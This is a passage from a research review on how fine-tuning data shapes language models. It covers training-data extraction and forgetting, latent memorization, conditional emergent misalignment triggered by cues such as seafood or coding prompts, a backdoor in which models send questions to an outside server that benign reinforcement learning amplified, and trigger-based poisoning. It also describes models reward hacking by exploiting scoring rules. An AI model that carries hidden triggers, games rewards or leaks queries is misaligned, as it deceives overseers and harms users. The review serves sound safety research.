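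To test whether these addresses would eventually have become extractable whatever the model trained on next, the researchers took four of them and replaced the intervening training text with fresh text, seven times for each address. The address became extractable in only 35.7% of the trials, so most of the replacement texts did not have this effect.

To find which later text made the addresses extractable, they deleted the later training text that matched the names in each address and repeated that stretch of training from the previous checkpoint. For Marlow's address, this would mean deleting later text with matching uses of "Ines" or "Marlow". Of 177 addresses that had shown assisted memorization, 167 could no longer be extracted.

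Part of this effect may occur because such extractions are fragile. In the earlier test, the address failed to appear in almost two thirds of the trials after the researchers replaced the text with other text. The deletions stopped 94% of the extractions while leaving the rest of the text in place, which suggests that matching names matter, but the earlier figure comes from only four addresses. Deleting an equal amount of text without matching names would give a better baseline.

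A separate analysis supports the same explanation. The researchers trained a simple classifier to distinguish addresses that showed assisted memorization from others with the same first name that had not been extracted. About 94% of the addresses it flagged had shown assisted memorization, and it flagged 87% of all those that had. By far the strongest predictor was how many pairs of neighboring tokens an address shared with text the model had trained on since the last checkpoint. Longer overlaps counted for much less, and overlap with older text slightly lowered the predicted likelihood. A later notice may therefore bring out Marlow's address by sharing only a few fragments with it. As in the retraining experiment, though, some of these addresses could be guesses the model assembled from familiar names and domains.

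### How quickly models forget

Later training can also make an example harder to recover. Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples*, define forgetting by the failure of an attack. A model has forgotten an example to a given degree if, some number of steps after last training on it, a privacy attack succeeds no more often than a chosen rate. They planted artificial secrets, called canaries, in the training data and then continued training without them. They measured how well a model had retained each canary by its exposure:

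exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the real secret)

The rank is the real secret's position when all possible secrets are ordered by how well the model predicts them, best first. An exposure of 14 means the real secret is in roughly the top 1 in 16,000, and each one-point drop doubles the number of guesses an attacker needs.

In a speech recognition model, canaries that had appeared 20 times had an exposure of 14.0 when the researchers removed them from the training data. After 10,000 more training steps, their exposure had dropped to 5.6, which made them about 330 times harder to guess. After another 40,000 steps, it was about 2, only slightly above the level for canaries the model had never seen. In a language model with 110 million parameters, exposure fell to the level for unseen canaries within 10,000 steps, but it had only reached about 2 before the canaries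 were removed.

Repetition slowed forgetting the most. In an image classifier, images shown ten times were still easier to detect after 20,000 further training steps than images shown once were after 200. Unusual images also stayed detectable longer than ordinary ones. So did images shown just before a cut in the learning rate, because the cut made later updates only a tenth as large.

Jagielski and colleagues also proved a result for a much simpler task, in which a model estimates the average of random points. Two training runs start from the same place but differ in their first example, which is v in one run and −v in the other. Both then continue on random points from a Gaussian cloud. After k steps, the difference between the two runs satisfies

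divergence ≤ (2α/k) × vᵀΣ⁻¹v

The divergence limits how well any attack can tell the runs apart, and α sets how much weight the divergence gives to rare outcomes. The matrix Σ describes how much the ordinary data varies in each direction. The limit shrinks as training continues, and it is small from the start if the ordinary data varies a lot in the direction of v, because that random variation hides the trace of the example. The trace stays visible for longer if the data hardly varies in that direction.

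The theorem gives one reason to expect nearby data to protect a record better than unrelated data does, which fits the CIFAR-100 images' failure to protect records. But the theorem applies only to estimating an average, so it is at most a guide to what happens in neural networks.

The forgetting in these experiments also depends on what the attacker knows. An attacker who knows the whole training set and the order of the examples can repeat the training with and without the target and check which result matches the real model. Against a small image classifier, this attack was still 97% accurate dozens of passes after the model had last seen the example. No outsider could do this to a large commercial model, so ordinary forgetting still has practical value. But forgetting can mean only that the example's trace has become too faint to find among other random changes. Jagielski and colleagues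 say that a failed attack cannot prove that a model has forgotten something.

*Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* (2026) reports that after self-training, in which a model trains further on text it has generated, the researchers could extract far fewer training passages. The number fell by about 97% in Pythia-1B, from 184 to nearly zero, and from about 540 to 34 in Pythia-6.9B. This drop is good for privacy, but the count alone does not show whether the passages are gone or only hidden.

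### Text that disappears and returns

Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025) give evidence in *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models* that text can be hidden in this way. They followed passages from the early training data of two models, Pythia-1B and Amber-7B. They kept only passages that seemed to occur once and that a compression program could not shorten much, so as to focus on rare and informative text. At regular checkpoints, they gave each model the first 32 tokens of a passage and counted how many edits would turn its output into the real next 64 tokens.

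The models never memorized the vast majority of these passages. For the rest, the number of edits rose and fell with no overall trend. Passages that a model had apparently forgotten came back about as often as others disappeared, even though, as far as the researchers could tell, the model had not trained on them again.

They then tested whether a missing passage was still stored. They chose passages that Pythia-1B got badly wrong at step 10,000 but reproduced almost exactly at some point in the next 10,000 steps. They added a little random noise to every weight of the step-10,000 model and recorded what it wrote, making 200 attempts with different noise. The best outputs matched the real text about as closely as the later model's did. The same method did not recover passages that the model never memorized or had not yet reached in training. The noise contains no text, so the model must already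 have stored most of what it needed.

The researchers drew 200 continuations from the unaltered model at each of four levels of randomness, but no level reliably recovered these passages. A tester who relied on sampling would have wrongly concluded that they were gone. Comparing probabilities took less compute and worked better, because the model assigned the hidden passages a much higher probability than it assigned to passages it had not memorized.

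The claim that each passage appeared only once is the weaker part of the evidence. The filter removed a passage if it shared a run of at least 30 tokens with another, but altered copies can escape such filters and still reinforce one another. Two of the published examples, a standard disclaimer about product claims and an automated message from a chat channel for Ubuntu users, look like text that would recur in slightly different forms. Huang, Yang and Potts, in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, inserted sequences into the continued training of Pythia models and found that verbatim memorization required a nontrivial amount of repetition. Some of the passages Duan and colleagues followed may therefore have come back because later text resembled them, as in assisted memorization.

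### When text fades and when it returns

These findings conflict less than they seem to because the researchers studied different kinds of text. Jagielski and colleagues tested their language model with canaries made of random tokens, which almost nothing in the later data could have reinforced. Duan and colleagues selected the few passages that had a lasting effect on the model. The Enron email addresses fell between these extremes because each full address was rare but consisted of common names and domains.

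Marlow's address is least likely to remain extractable if it appears once, early in training, and the model then makes many large updates on varied text that shares no fragments with it. The address will probably last longer if it appears several times, or late in training when updates are small. If later text mentions other people called Ines or other staff at Kiln Street, the model may output the address even though it did not before. Varied data of the same general kind therefore helps to obscure an example's trace, but text that shares the example's particular wording can make it extractable again.

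Training on text that is similar in some way other than wording may also make memorized text extractable. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, fine-tuned three commercial-scale models to expand plot summaries into prose, using novels by Haruki Murakami. The models then reproduced long passages from books by other authors, which they must have learned earlier. Models fine-tuned on synthetic stories reproduced far less.

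Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, rejects the study's headline figures for how much of each book the models reproduced. Those figures count matches of only five words, and a model could have assembled such short phrases from the detailed summaries in the prompts. But Cooper accepts the long passages, some hundreds of words long, as genuine extraction, and considers it well established that fine-tuning can bring out text memorized earlier. Many of the books were very popular and probably appeared many times in the training data, so the result does not show that a text seen once would survive similarly.

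A test that finds no leak therefore applies only to the model as it was when tested. Borkar and colleagues recommend that privacy tests after each stage of training cover everything the model has ever trained on, not just the most recent data.

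## Mixing in benign examples can confine a behavior to certain contexts

A tester can check whether a model gives out Marlow's address by searching its output for one string. A learned behavior is harder to check because it can show up in answers to prompts that look nothing like the training data. This is a problem for a developer who adds good examples to counteract fine-tuning data that teaches a model to misbehave. In several recent experiments, the added examples made the model's answers to ordinary questions look normal, but the model still misbehaved when a prompt resembled the bad data. Most of these experiments used hundreds or thousands of bad examples, so the results may not carry over to a behavior that appears only once or twice in the training data.

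### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code. The answers contained security flaws that the users had not asked for and were not warned about. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for broad misbehavior caused by training on a narrow kind of bad behavior.

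Researchers usually test for this misalignment by asking the model eight open-ended questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", many times. A second model grades the answers, and the misalignment rate is the share of coherent answers that it grades as misaligned, for example because they recommend a crime.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect after training GPT-4o on incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. To explain it, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, to find features that became more active after this training. The most important one had been most active on pretraining text that quoted morally questionable characters. When they strengthened this "toxic persona" feature in the original GPT-4o,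 the model gave misaligned answers, and when they weakened it in the misaligned models, those models became less misaligned.

They propose that a model learns to imitate many kinds of characters during pretraining. Imitating a malicious character makes bad code or bad advice more likely, so fine-tuning on such data strengthens the model's tendency to imitate that character, including its other habits.

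### Good examples clear the standard test

Wang and colleagues also varied the share of incorrect answers in a training set of 6,000 examples. With subtly wrong health advice, misaligned answers appeared when a quarter of the examples were bad. With insecure code, it took three quarters. Models trained on sets with 5% bad examples scored 0% for misalignment, but their toxic persona feature was already clearly more active. The bad examples had changed the models in a way that could not be seen in their answers to the test questions, so a developer could not safely rely on the 0% score.

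Because the total was fixed, a set with 5% bad examples contained only 300 of them, compared with 6,000 in the all-bad set. Some of the improvement must therefore come from having fewer bad examples, and the experiment cannot separate this effect from that of the good examples.

### Poisonous fish recipes

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested whether the benign data had removed the misalignment or only hidden it. They generated thousands of recipes in which every fish or seafood dish contained something poisonous and every other dish was safe. One baked cod recipe listed a toxic plant among the herbs. The poisonous recipes made up 10, 20 or 30% of the training set, and the safe ones served as contrasting examples.

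The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and its successor GPT-4.1 on these sets for one pass. They then asked the eight standard questions in two versions, an ordinary one and one that mentioned fish or the sea, and sampled 100 answers to each. They highlight three of the questions for GPT-4o trained with 20% poisonous recipes:

| Subject of the question | Misaligned, ordinary version | Misaligned, sea-related version |
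|---|---|---|
| Making a quick buck (in the maritime industry) | 0% | 4.3% |
| Choosing historical guests for a dinner party (with seafood) | 0% | 1.4% |
| Being bored on a trip (a fishing trip) | 0% | 8.7% |

The same model did as well as the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. Models with ordinary emergent misalignment do worse on it. The model would therefore have passed two standard checks, even though it gave harmful answers to almost one in eleven users who said they were bored on a fishing trip. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment.

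The separation was less complete in GPT-4.1. The main results report no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but a more detailed breakdown shows that GPT-4.1 gave some even with 10% poisonous recipes, and they became more noticeable at 30%.

In *ContextLift*, Mai and Kaczér (2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller open model, using 1,200 poisonous recipes and 4,800 safe ones. The model gave misaligned answers to 5.4% of ordinary questions, 17.8% of questions that followed a sentence about the sea, and 25.3% of those that followed a sentence about cooking. The last figure is surprising because four fifths of the training recipes were harmless. The model had evidently not learned that only fish recipes should contain poison, and instead treated cooking in general as a cue.

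### Insecure code among ordinary conversations

In a second experiment, Dubiński and colleagues mixed the insecure code with unrelated data, made up of everyday requests from a public dataset and helpful, harmless answers written by GPT-4.1. As a cue, they used a system prompt, a standing instruction the model receives before the user's question. The prompt contained instructions to fill in a template and format the answer as a Python string, and no harmful request.

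| Model | No cue, any mix up to 90% insecure code | Coding cue, 20% insecure code | Coding cue, 90% insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

When ordinary conversations made up just 10% of the training data, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. With the cue present, 25.0% of its answers were misaligned, and raising the share of ordinary conversations to 80% lowered that only to 22.3%. Some misalignment remained under the cue even when insecure code made up just 5% of the data.

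Misalignment also rose with cues other than this instruction. The researchers saw an increase when they placed the question inside a template for a web application, and a smaller one when they only added that the user was a professional Python programmer. The pattern also appeared in the open model DeepSeek-V3.1, both with insecure code and with bad advice about computer security. For the security advice, the cue was a request to explain the answer to a complete beginner, which few testers would think to try.

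This effect does not appear in every model. Qwen2.5-7B barely became misaligned when Mai and Kaczér trained it on the same mixes of code and conversation, and the coding cue made no difference.

### Why a cue brings the behavior back

Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on bad examples makes a model more inclined to misbehave both in general and specifically in contexts like the training data. Both changes make the bad answers more probable, so training doesn't favor one over the other. GPT-4o showed both after fine-tuning on insecure code alone. About 20% of its answers to ordinary prompts were misaligned, compared with 65% of its answers to prompts that evoke coding.

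Benign examples oppose a general inclination to misbehave but not one tied to code, because only the general inclination makes the benign answers less probable. At each training step, the update to the weights combines a gradient from every example in the batch. Adding a benign example does not change the gradient that a bad example contributes at the current weights, but it adds another gradient that opposes misbehavior on prompts like its own. The model therefore keeps learning to misbehave on prompts like those in the bad data while learning not to on prompts like those in the benign data.

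A toy model with invented numbers makes this more precise. Suppose a model's tendency to misbehave is

tendency = g + c × r

where g is its general tendency, c is its tendency in the context of the bad examples, and r measures how closely a prompt resembles that context, from 0 to 1. The bad examples have r = 1 and push the total toward 1. The benign examples have r = 0 and push it toward 0. With bad examples alone, training that starts from zero raises g and c equally, to 0.5 each. With both kinds, the only solution that fits all the data is g = 0 and c = 1.

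| Prompt | Tendency after bad examples only | Tendency after both kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question (r = 0) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Question with a partial cue (r = 0.5) | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Request like the bad examples (r = 1) | 1 | 1 |

In this model, the benign data eliminates misbehavior on ordinary questions, reduces it under a partial cue, and leaves it unchanged on requests like those in the bad data. The context-specific part of the tendency doubles to compensate for the loss of the general part.

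### How much the benign data weakened

Real models follow roughly the same pattern. Mai and Kaczér fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 5,400 examples of bad advice, then repeated the training with the same examples plus 1,080 ordinary requests with good answers. Any improvement therefore came from the added data. Each cue was a single sentence about the user's situation, such as being in the middle of changing a company's passwords, and was followed by one of the standard questions.

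| Misaligned answers to | Added data | Security advice | Legal advice | Medical advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | None | 36.0% | 37.7% | 34.4% |
| Ordinary questions | Benign | 1.9% | 2.9% | 5.6% |
| Questions after a cue | None | 63.4% | 69.5% | 75.3% |
| Questions after a cue | Benign | 18.9% | 41.9% | 58.2% |
| Requests for the kind of advice in training | None | 91.3% | 94.1% | 98.3% |
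| Requests for the kind of advice in training | Benign | 93.8% | 94.1% | 98.8% |

The middle rows support Dubiński and colleagues' point that benign data reduces misalignment with cues as well as without them. A user who mentions passwords in passing is much better off with the second security model than with the first. The reduction may be smaller than it looks, because about 40% of the first model's answers after a cue were too incoherent to count, and excluding them inflates its misalignment rate.

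The last two rows show that the behavior in the training data itself did not weaken at all, which suggests that the benign data was restricting the bad behavior to a narrower set of prompts. A tester who looked only at the first two rows might think the benign data was gradually removing the behavior, and that adding more would remove it completely.

A question about money that follows a sentence about passwords could be read partly as a request for security advice, and bad security advice is what the model was trained to give. Mai and Kaczér therefore looked separately at the prompts that nobody could reasonably read as such a request. On those, the models with added benign data still gave misaligned answers 17.0%, 35.9% and 52.4% of the time, so this ambiguity doesn't explain most of the effect. Unrelated sentences of the same form, about things like labeling spice jars, had little effect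 in the security and legal models but produced 11.7% misaligned answers in the medical model.

The trend also does not hold for every question. When Dubiński and colleagues offered GPT-4o one wish under the coding cue, the misalignment rate fell over part of the range as the share of insecure code rose. To rule out chance, they trained six models at each of three mixing shares, and the confidence intervals at the peak and the low point did not overlap. So for this question, replacing some of the insecure code with benign data made the answers under the cue more often misaligned. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports more extreme cases, in which models learned a behavior only after the researchers added clean data.

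### Benign examples that include the cue

If the explanation is right, benign data should work better when it includes the context of the bad examples. To test this, Mai and Kaczér kept half of their 1,080 benign examples and replaced the rest with copies of that half. They added a sentence from a random prompt in the fine-tuning data to each copy. In one copy, the user says their company has just detected a possible security breach, then asks an unrelated question about professional chefs and gets the original good answer.

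Variants of the experiment changed only what the copies contained:

| Copies contain | Security, after a cue | Legal, after a cue | Medical, after a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 22.1% | 39.8% | 59.1% |
| A sentence from everyday conversations | 6.0% | 15.3% | 22.3% |
| A sentence from the fine-tuning data | 2.6% | 6.1% | 12.8% |

All three versions had the same number of training examples, so the large differences come from the added sentences. This comparison is the best evidence for the explanation because the added sentences change the link between context and bad answers without changing the bad examples. Sentences about everyday matters gave most of the benefit, so a developer can get much of the protection without knowing what the bad data is about. This also suggests that the models had partly learned to misbehave whenever a user described any situation before asking a question.

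The method confines the behavior more tightly but doesn't remove it. When users asked directly for security, legal or medical advice, 93 to 99% of the answers were still bad. Mai and Kaczér count this as a success because they designed the method for companies that fine-tune models on customers' data and want the customer's task to work as intended. Someone who wanted to remove the bad advice would need to train the model on good answers to those same requests, so that it couldn't use the prompt to determine which kind of answer to give.

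The method also covers only contexts that appear in the prompts it copies from. Inoculation prompting, in which developers add an instruction to the training prompts to explain the bad behavior, has a related problem. Dubiński and colleagues found that prompts resembling that instruction could bring the behavior back.

### Benign training afterwards

Developers often discover a problem only after the model has learned it, when the remaining option is to train it further on good data. This can work quickly. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT-4o model that had been trained on insecure code, this time using secure code. After about 120 examples, its misalignment rate had fallen to 0.1%, which was a single ambiguous answer. Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead reduced the rate to 0.5%.

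By the end of the experiment, however, the model that had trained on secure code was less likely to show the original behavior, writing insecure code, than the model that had trained on health advice. Wang and colleagues suggest that data from the same domain may reverse the original training more effectively, while data from another domain mainly stops the behavior from spreading.

Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 ordinary conversations. After 10,000 conversations, at most 0.1% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned. With the coding cue, the rate was 0.41%, compared with 0% for GPT-4o without either stage of training. They rightly describe this as a failure that standard tests would miss, but the remaining rate is tiny. If it covers all three training runs, it amounts to about ten answers in 2,400. The misaligned answers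 came from only two of the eight questions. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 also still gave misaligned answers with the cue, DeepSeek even after about 43,000 conversations.

Their mixing experiment is a more informative comparison. GPT-4o trained on a mix of four conversations per insecure code example gave misaligned answers under the cue 22.3% of the time. When the conversations came after the insecure code, fewer than two per example reduced the rate to 0.41%. The experiments were not designed as a matched pair, but the difference is large, and the gradient explanation accounts for it. In a mixed set, the insecure code keeps reinforcing the behavior throughout training. When training continues on conversations alone, nothing reinforces the behavior, and the updates can gradually weaken it even in contexts the conversations don't directly address.

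*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports the same difference for a behavior that the developers wanted to keep. Including text written by the original model in the training mix from the start preserved the new behavior, but training on that text afterwards eroded it. The two results come from separate runs, so only the direction of the difference is reliable.

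One reason not to rely too heavily on later training is that the speed of the recovery may be partly an artifact. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) alternated between risky and safe financial advice when fine-tuning Qwen2.5-14B. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to restore the model's alignment, and it stayed aligned even when they trained it on the risky advice again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After they matched the lengths, most of the apparent quick recovery disappeared, and they could make the recovered model misaligned again. Experiments that measure the effect of added data therefore need to ensure that it doesn't differ from the bad data in superficial ways, such as length.

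The other reason is that the later training may cover too few situations. Dubiński and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic on models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks and had become broadly misaligned as a result. Safety training on chat-like prompts removed the misalignment from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests in which the model carried out tasks with tools.

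### Reinforcement learning can bring a hidden behavior back

Many developers follow fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes high-reward attempts more likely. A behavior that is almost undetectable after fine-tuning can become more common during this stage, even if nobody has tampered with the tasks or the rewards.

In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 on clean data plus a small number of examples that taught the models to send questions to an outside server and use its answers. After fine-tuning, the models did this at most 0.2% of the time. After reinforcement learning on unmodified data, they did it on 40 to 98% of prompts of the kinds used in that training, and on 13 to 30% of prompts from other sources.

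The behavior grew because the server gave correct answers. In training, the model tries each question several times, and the attempts that score better than the others are reinforced. On a hard question, an attempt that used the server would usually beat the rest, so even a rare success made the behavior a little more common, which produced more successes. In one Qwen3-8B run, the behavior did not appear during the first 144 training steps, so a tester sampling from the model then would have seen no sign of it. By step 300, it appeared in nearly every attempt.

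The behavior was hidden, in the sense used for Marlow's address, because it returned after further training that contained no examples of it. Reinforcement learning could hardly have created it, since a model that had never seen the server's address would have had no way to guess it. But when Lai and colleagues repeated the procedure on a model with fewer planted examples, the behavior did not return. It may have been closer to suppressed in that model, or the model may just never have happened to try it during the run.

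Lai and colleagues expect reinforcement learning to leave a behavior alone if it does not affect the reward, and to suppress it if it lowers the reward. They did not test either case, but both predictions follow from how reinforcement learning works. Insecure code is a difficult case because tests of whether a program runs correctly may not detect its security flaws. If the insecure version is easier to get working, reinforcement learning on ordinary programming tasks could favor it, even after benign data has made it rare.

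## When contrasting examples strengthen a rare behavior, and when added data dilutes it

Training on insecure code alone can teach a model to misbehave, and adding benign data narrows the range of prompts that bring out the misbehavior. Clarke and colleagues studied bad examples that taught a model almost nothing until the researchers added good ones. They call this homeopathic learning, after the belief that diluting a remedy makes it stronger. Other groups have found that extra clean data either weakens a planted behavior or has no effect on it. Some of the apparent conflict arises because the experiments differ in what the added data shares with the bad examples and in whether a trigger marks the bad examples.

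### German answers from lists of numbers

The main experiment builds on subliminal learning, an effect that Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. One copy of a model, the teacher, receives an instruction such as "You love owls" and writes lists of numbers. A second copy, the student, trains on the lists without seeing the instruction, and often comes to prefer owls too. Researchers still disagree about the mechanism. One explanation, reviewed in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026), is that the instruction shifts the teacher's internal activity in a certain direction, and a student that starts from the same weights shifts the same way as it learns to reproduce the teacher's numbers. The effect is unreliable, and *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports meaningful transfer in only one of the four models tested.

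Clarke and colleagues told Qwen3-8B, an open model, to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 number lists for a user called Michael. These lists were the poisoned examples, planted to teach an unwanted behavior. A strict format filter removed any list that contained words. The same model, without the German instruction, wrote clean lists for users with other names or no name. The researchers then fine-tuned fresh copies of the model and asked them ten everyday questions, with and without the name Michael.

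Students trained only on the poisoned lists never answered in German. Students trained on the same lists plus 100,000 clean ones answered in German 72.0% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and 0% of the time otherwise. Clean lists alone had no effect either. The poisoned lists therefore had a measured influence of 72 percentage points, but only when the clean lists were also in the training data.

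The mixture also has 21 times as many examples, so its students trained for longer. Clarke and colleagues checked whether longer training or more data could explain the result:

| Training data | Training steps | German answers to Michael |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 poisoned lists, repeated | 8,210 | 0% |
| 100,000 poisoned lists | 7,820 | At most 4.0% |
| 5,000 poisoned and 100,000 clean lists | 8,210 | 72.0% |

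The second row is the more important control, because from the first row alone we couldn't tell whether the student just needed more variety. In subliminal learning, repeating old examples is a poor substitute for new ones. When Feng and colleagues trained students on 10,000 lists for 40 passes, most still acquired less of the teacher's preference than students that saw 25,800 different lists twice.

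In another version, Clarke and colleagues kept the total at 30,000 lists and varied the poisoned share. The rate of German answers was 0% with no poisoned lists, peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned, and fell to 0% when all of them were. A second set of runs showed the same rise and fall, but the rate at 30% poisoned was only 36.7%, so the height of the peak is uncertain.

### Bird names, reward hacking and handwritten digits

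Subliminal learning is a strange enough effect that the result might have been peculiar to it. Clarke and colleagues therefore tried three settings without a teacher model:

| Behavior | Trigger | Poisoned data only, with trigger | Clean data added, with trigger | Clean data added, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering in German | The name Michael | 0% | 72.0% | 0% |
| 19th-century persona | The name Michael | 8.1% | 71.9% | At most 6.1% |
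| Misaligned answers | An inoculation prompt | 6.7% | 15.7% | 4.5% |
| Classifying other digits as 7 | A white patch | 9.8% | 60.5% | At most 0.3% |

For the second row, the poisoned examples were 600 requests from Michael for the name of a bird, each answered with an obsolete name from a book of 1838. The clean examples were 20,000 requests from James or Alice, answered with names from the same book that are still in use. The student then answered Michael's questions about subjects like warfare and medicine as if it were living in the 19th century. The figure of 71.9% is probably too high, because a second model judged the answers leniently. A person checked a sample of the answers that model had counted in related runs and found a coherent persona in only 55.5% of them. Much of the rest contained archaic fragments, which also appeared only in answers to Michael.

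The extra steps and clean data alone did not produce the persona. The smaller model Gemma-3-4b-it reached 77.3% with the full set of 600 poisoned examples, but only 7.7% with 100 poisoned examples when the total amount of data and number of steps were kept the same.

The third row involves inoculation prompting, which Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested as a way to stop models from learning bad habits from flawed training data. If some of the data contains code written to cheat on tests, for example, the developer adds an instruction to the training prompts that tells the model to hard-code the solution. The instruction then accounts for the cheating, so training changes the model's behavior less when the instruction is absent. Clarke and colleagues saw this when they trained students on risky financial advice. When the training data had no inoculation prompt, 54.0% of a student's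 answers to other questions were misaligned. When it had one, the instruction became a trigger for misalignment, and the rate was 53.4% on prompts with the instruction and 11.3% on prompts without it.

In the main inoculation experiment, the poisoned examples were answers that exploit a scoring rule, each paired with an inoculation prompt. One task was to define "genetic algorithm", with a higher score for a higher share of technical terms, and the answer was a bare list of such terms. The clean examples were the original model's own answers to similar tasks under an ordinary prompt. Every training set had 970 examples, and every run had the same number of steps. Training on 194 poisoned and 776 clean examples produced a misalignment rate of 15.7% under the inoculation prompt, compared with 6.7% for training on 970 poisoned examples. Replacing four fifths of the poisoned examples with clean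 ones therefore more than doubled the rate. The change is modest in absolute terms, since even the untrained model scored 4.3%.

In the digit experiment, researchers trained a small image classifier on data that included 500 poisoned examples, which were handwritten digits from 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner and the false label 7. The training set also contained correctly labeled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s without the patch. The trained network classified only 9.8% of 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7 when they carried the patch. When the researchers added 9,000 correctly labeled digits from 0 to 4 without the patch, the rate rose to 60.5%. It rose even though each poisoned digit appeared about 8 times in training instead of 38, because the number of steps was fixed.

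The same networks also showed the confinement that occurs in conditional misalignment. When trained without the clean digits, they learned to classify 0s to 4s as 7 with or without the patch, and misclassified 83.5% of the unpatched ones this way. Adding the clean digits removed that error, so the networks classified the poisoned kinds of digit as 7 only when the patch was present. It also spread the behavior to patched digits of kinds that had not been poisoned.

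### Why contrast strengthens the trigger

In the poisoned lists, the task of continuing a list and the name Michael always occur together, so either could explain the tendency toward German. Clarke and colleagues suggest that the model learns to link the tendency mostly to the task, because the task shapes the whole prompt and answer while the name is a single word, so this link fits the data with a smaller change to the model. The tendency therefore doesn't show on everyday questions, which contain no number lists. Clean lists contain the task without the tendency, so they make the name the better explanation.

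Psychologists see a similar effect in conditioning. If a light and a tone always come before food, an animal that already associates the light with food learns little about the tone. Presenting the light without food weakens that association and lets the tone's association with food grow stronger.

A regression model makes the argument precise. Suppose the poisoned examples show the trait at strength 1. Let u be the part that the student attributes to the task and v the part it attributes to the trigger. Ridge regression, which fits data while penalizing large coefficients, chooses u and v to minimize

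n_p(1 − u − v)² + q n_c u² + a u² + c v²

The symbols have these meanings:

- n_p is the number of poisoned examples. They contain both the task and the trigger, so the first term is smallest when u + v = 1.
- n_c is the number of clean examples. They contain the task but not the trait, so the second term is smallest when u = 0.
- q measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same task.
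- a and c are the penalties for changing the model's response to the task and to the trigger. They work like a extra clean examples with only the task and c extra clean examples with only the trigger. Since the task is the stronger feature, a is much smaller than c.

At the minimum, both derivatives are zero, which gives

n_p(1 − u − v) = (a + q n_c)u = cv

The three quantities 1 − u − v, u and v add up to 1, so they divide it in inverse proportion to n_p, a + q n_c and c. An everyday prompt that mentions Michael contains the trigger but not the task, so the student shows only v. Solving for v gives the fraction L of the trait that appears on such a prompt:

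L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q n_c))

Clarke and colleagues illustrate this with a = 50 and c = 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean data, L = 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 0.03. With 100,000 matching clean examples, L = 1/(1 + 0.3 + 0.015), or about 0.76. The clean data acts on the last term in the denominator, and how much it helps depends on q:

| Clean examples | L, same task (q = 1) | L, loosely similar task (q = 0.01) | L, unrelated data (q = 0) |
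|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | 0.69 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| 100,000 | 0.76 | 0.37 | 0.03 |

With 100,000 poisoned examples and no clean data, L stays at about 0.03, which agrees with the control for the amount of data. The constants are illustrative, so the match in shape is better evidence than the match between 0.76 and 72.0%.

Measurements of the students' internal activity also support the explanation. Clarke and colleagues found the direction in which the German instruction shifts the original model's internal activity, then measured how far training moved each student in that direction. The instruction produces a shift of 736 on their scale. A student trained on 100,000 poisoned lists moved by 100 on prompts with Michael and 51 on other prompts, although it answered all of them in English. A student trained on the mixture moved by 600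 on prompts with Michael and hardly at all on others. Training on the poisoned lists alone therefore left a faint trace that testing the student's answers would not have revealed.

The regression model fails in one important case. It predicts that poisoned data alone never has much effect, but Gemma began to answer Michael in German after training on about 50,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones, and always did so after 200,000. Clean data was essential only with intermediate amounts of poisoned data.

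### Which kinds of nearby data have this effect

The German answers depend on the trigger. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from every list, the rate of German answers fell to 0% in all nine settings they tried, including some where it had exceeded 90%.

The clean data also has to resemble the poisoned data. In the inoculation experiment, the researchers kept the 194 poisoned examples and replaced the 776 clean ones with other public datasets:

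| Clean data | Misaligned answers under the inoculation prompt |
|---|---|
| The model's own answers to similar tasks | 15.7% |
| General instructions | 9.7% |
| Coding instructions | 8.8% |
| Science and logic questions | 7.6% |
| Math word problems | 6.0% |
| None (970 poisoned examples) | 6.7% |

General instructions strengthened the behavior somewhat here, perhaps because the poisoned tasks were also short everyday requests. They did not strengthen it in the number experiment. Replacing all the clean lists with general instructions reduced the rate of German answers to 0%, while replacing half of them cut it from 33.6% to 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on who had written the answers. So unrelated data can weaken the effect, but some of it survives as long as some contrasting examples remain.

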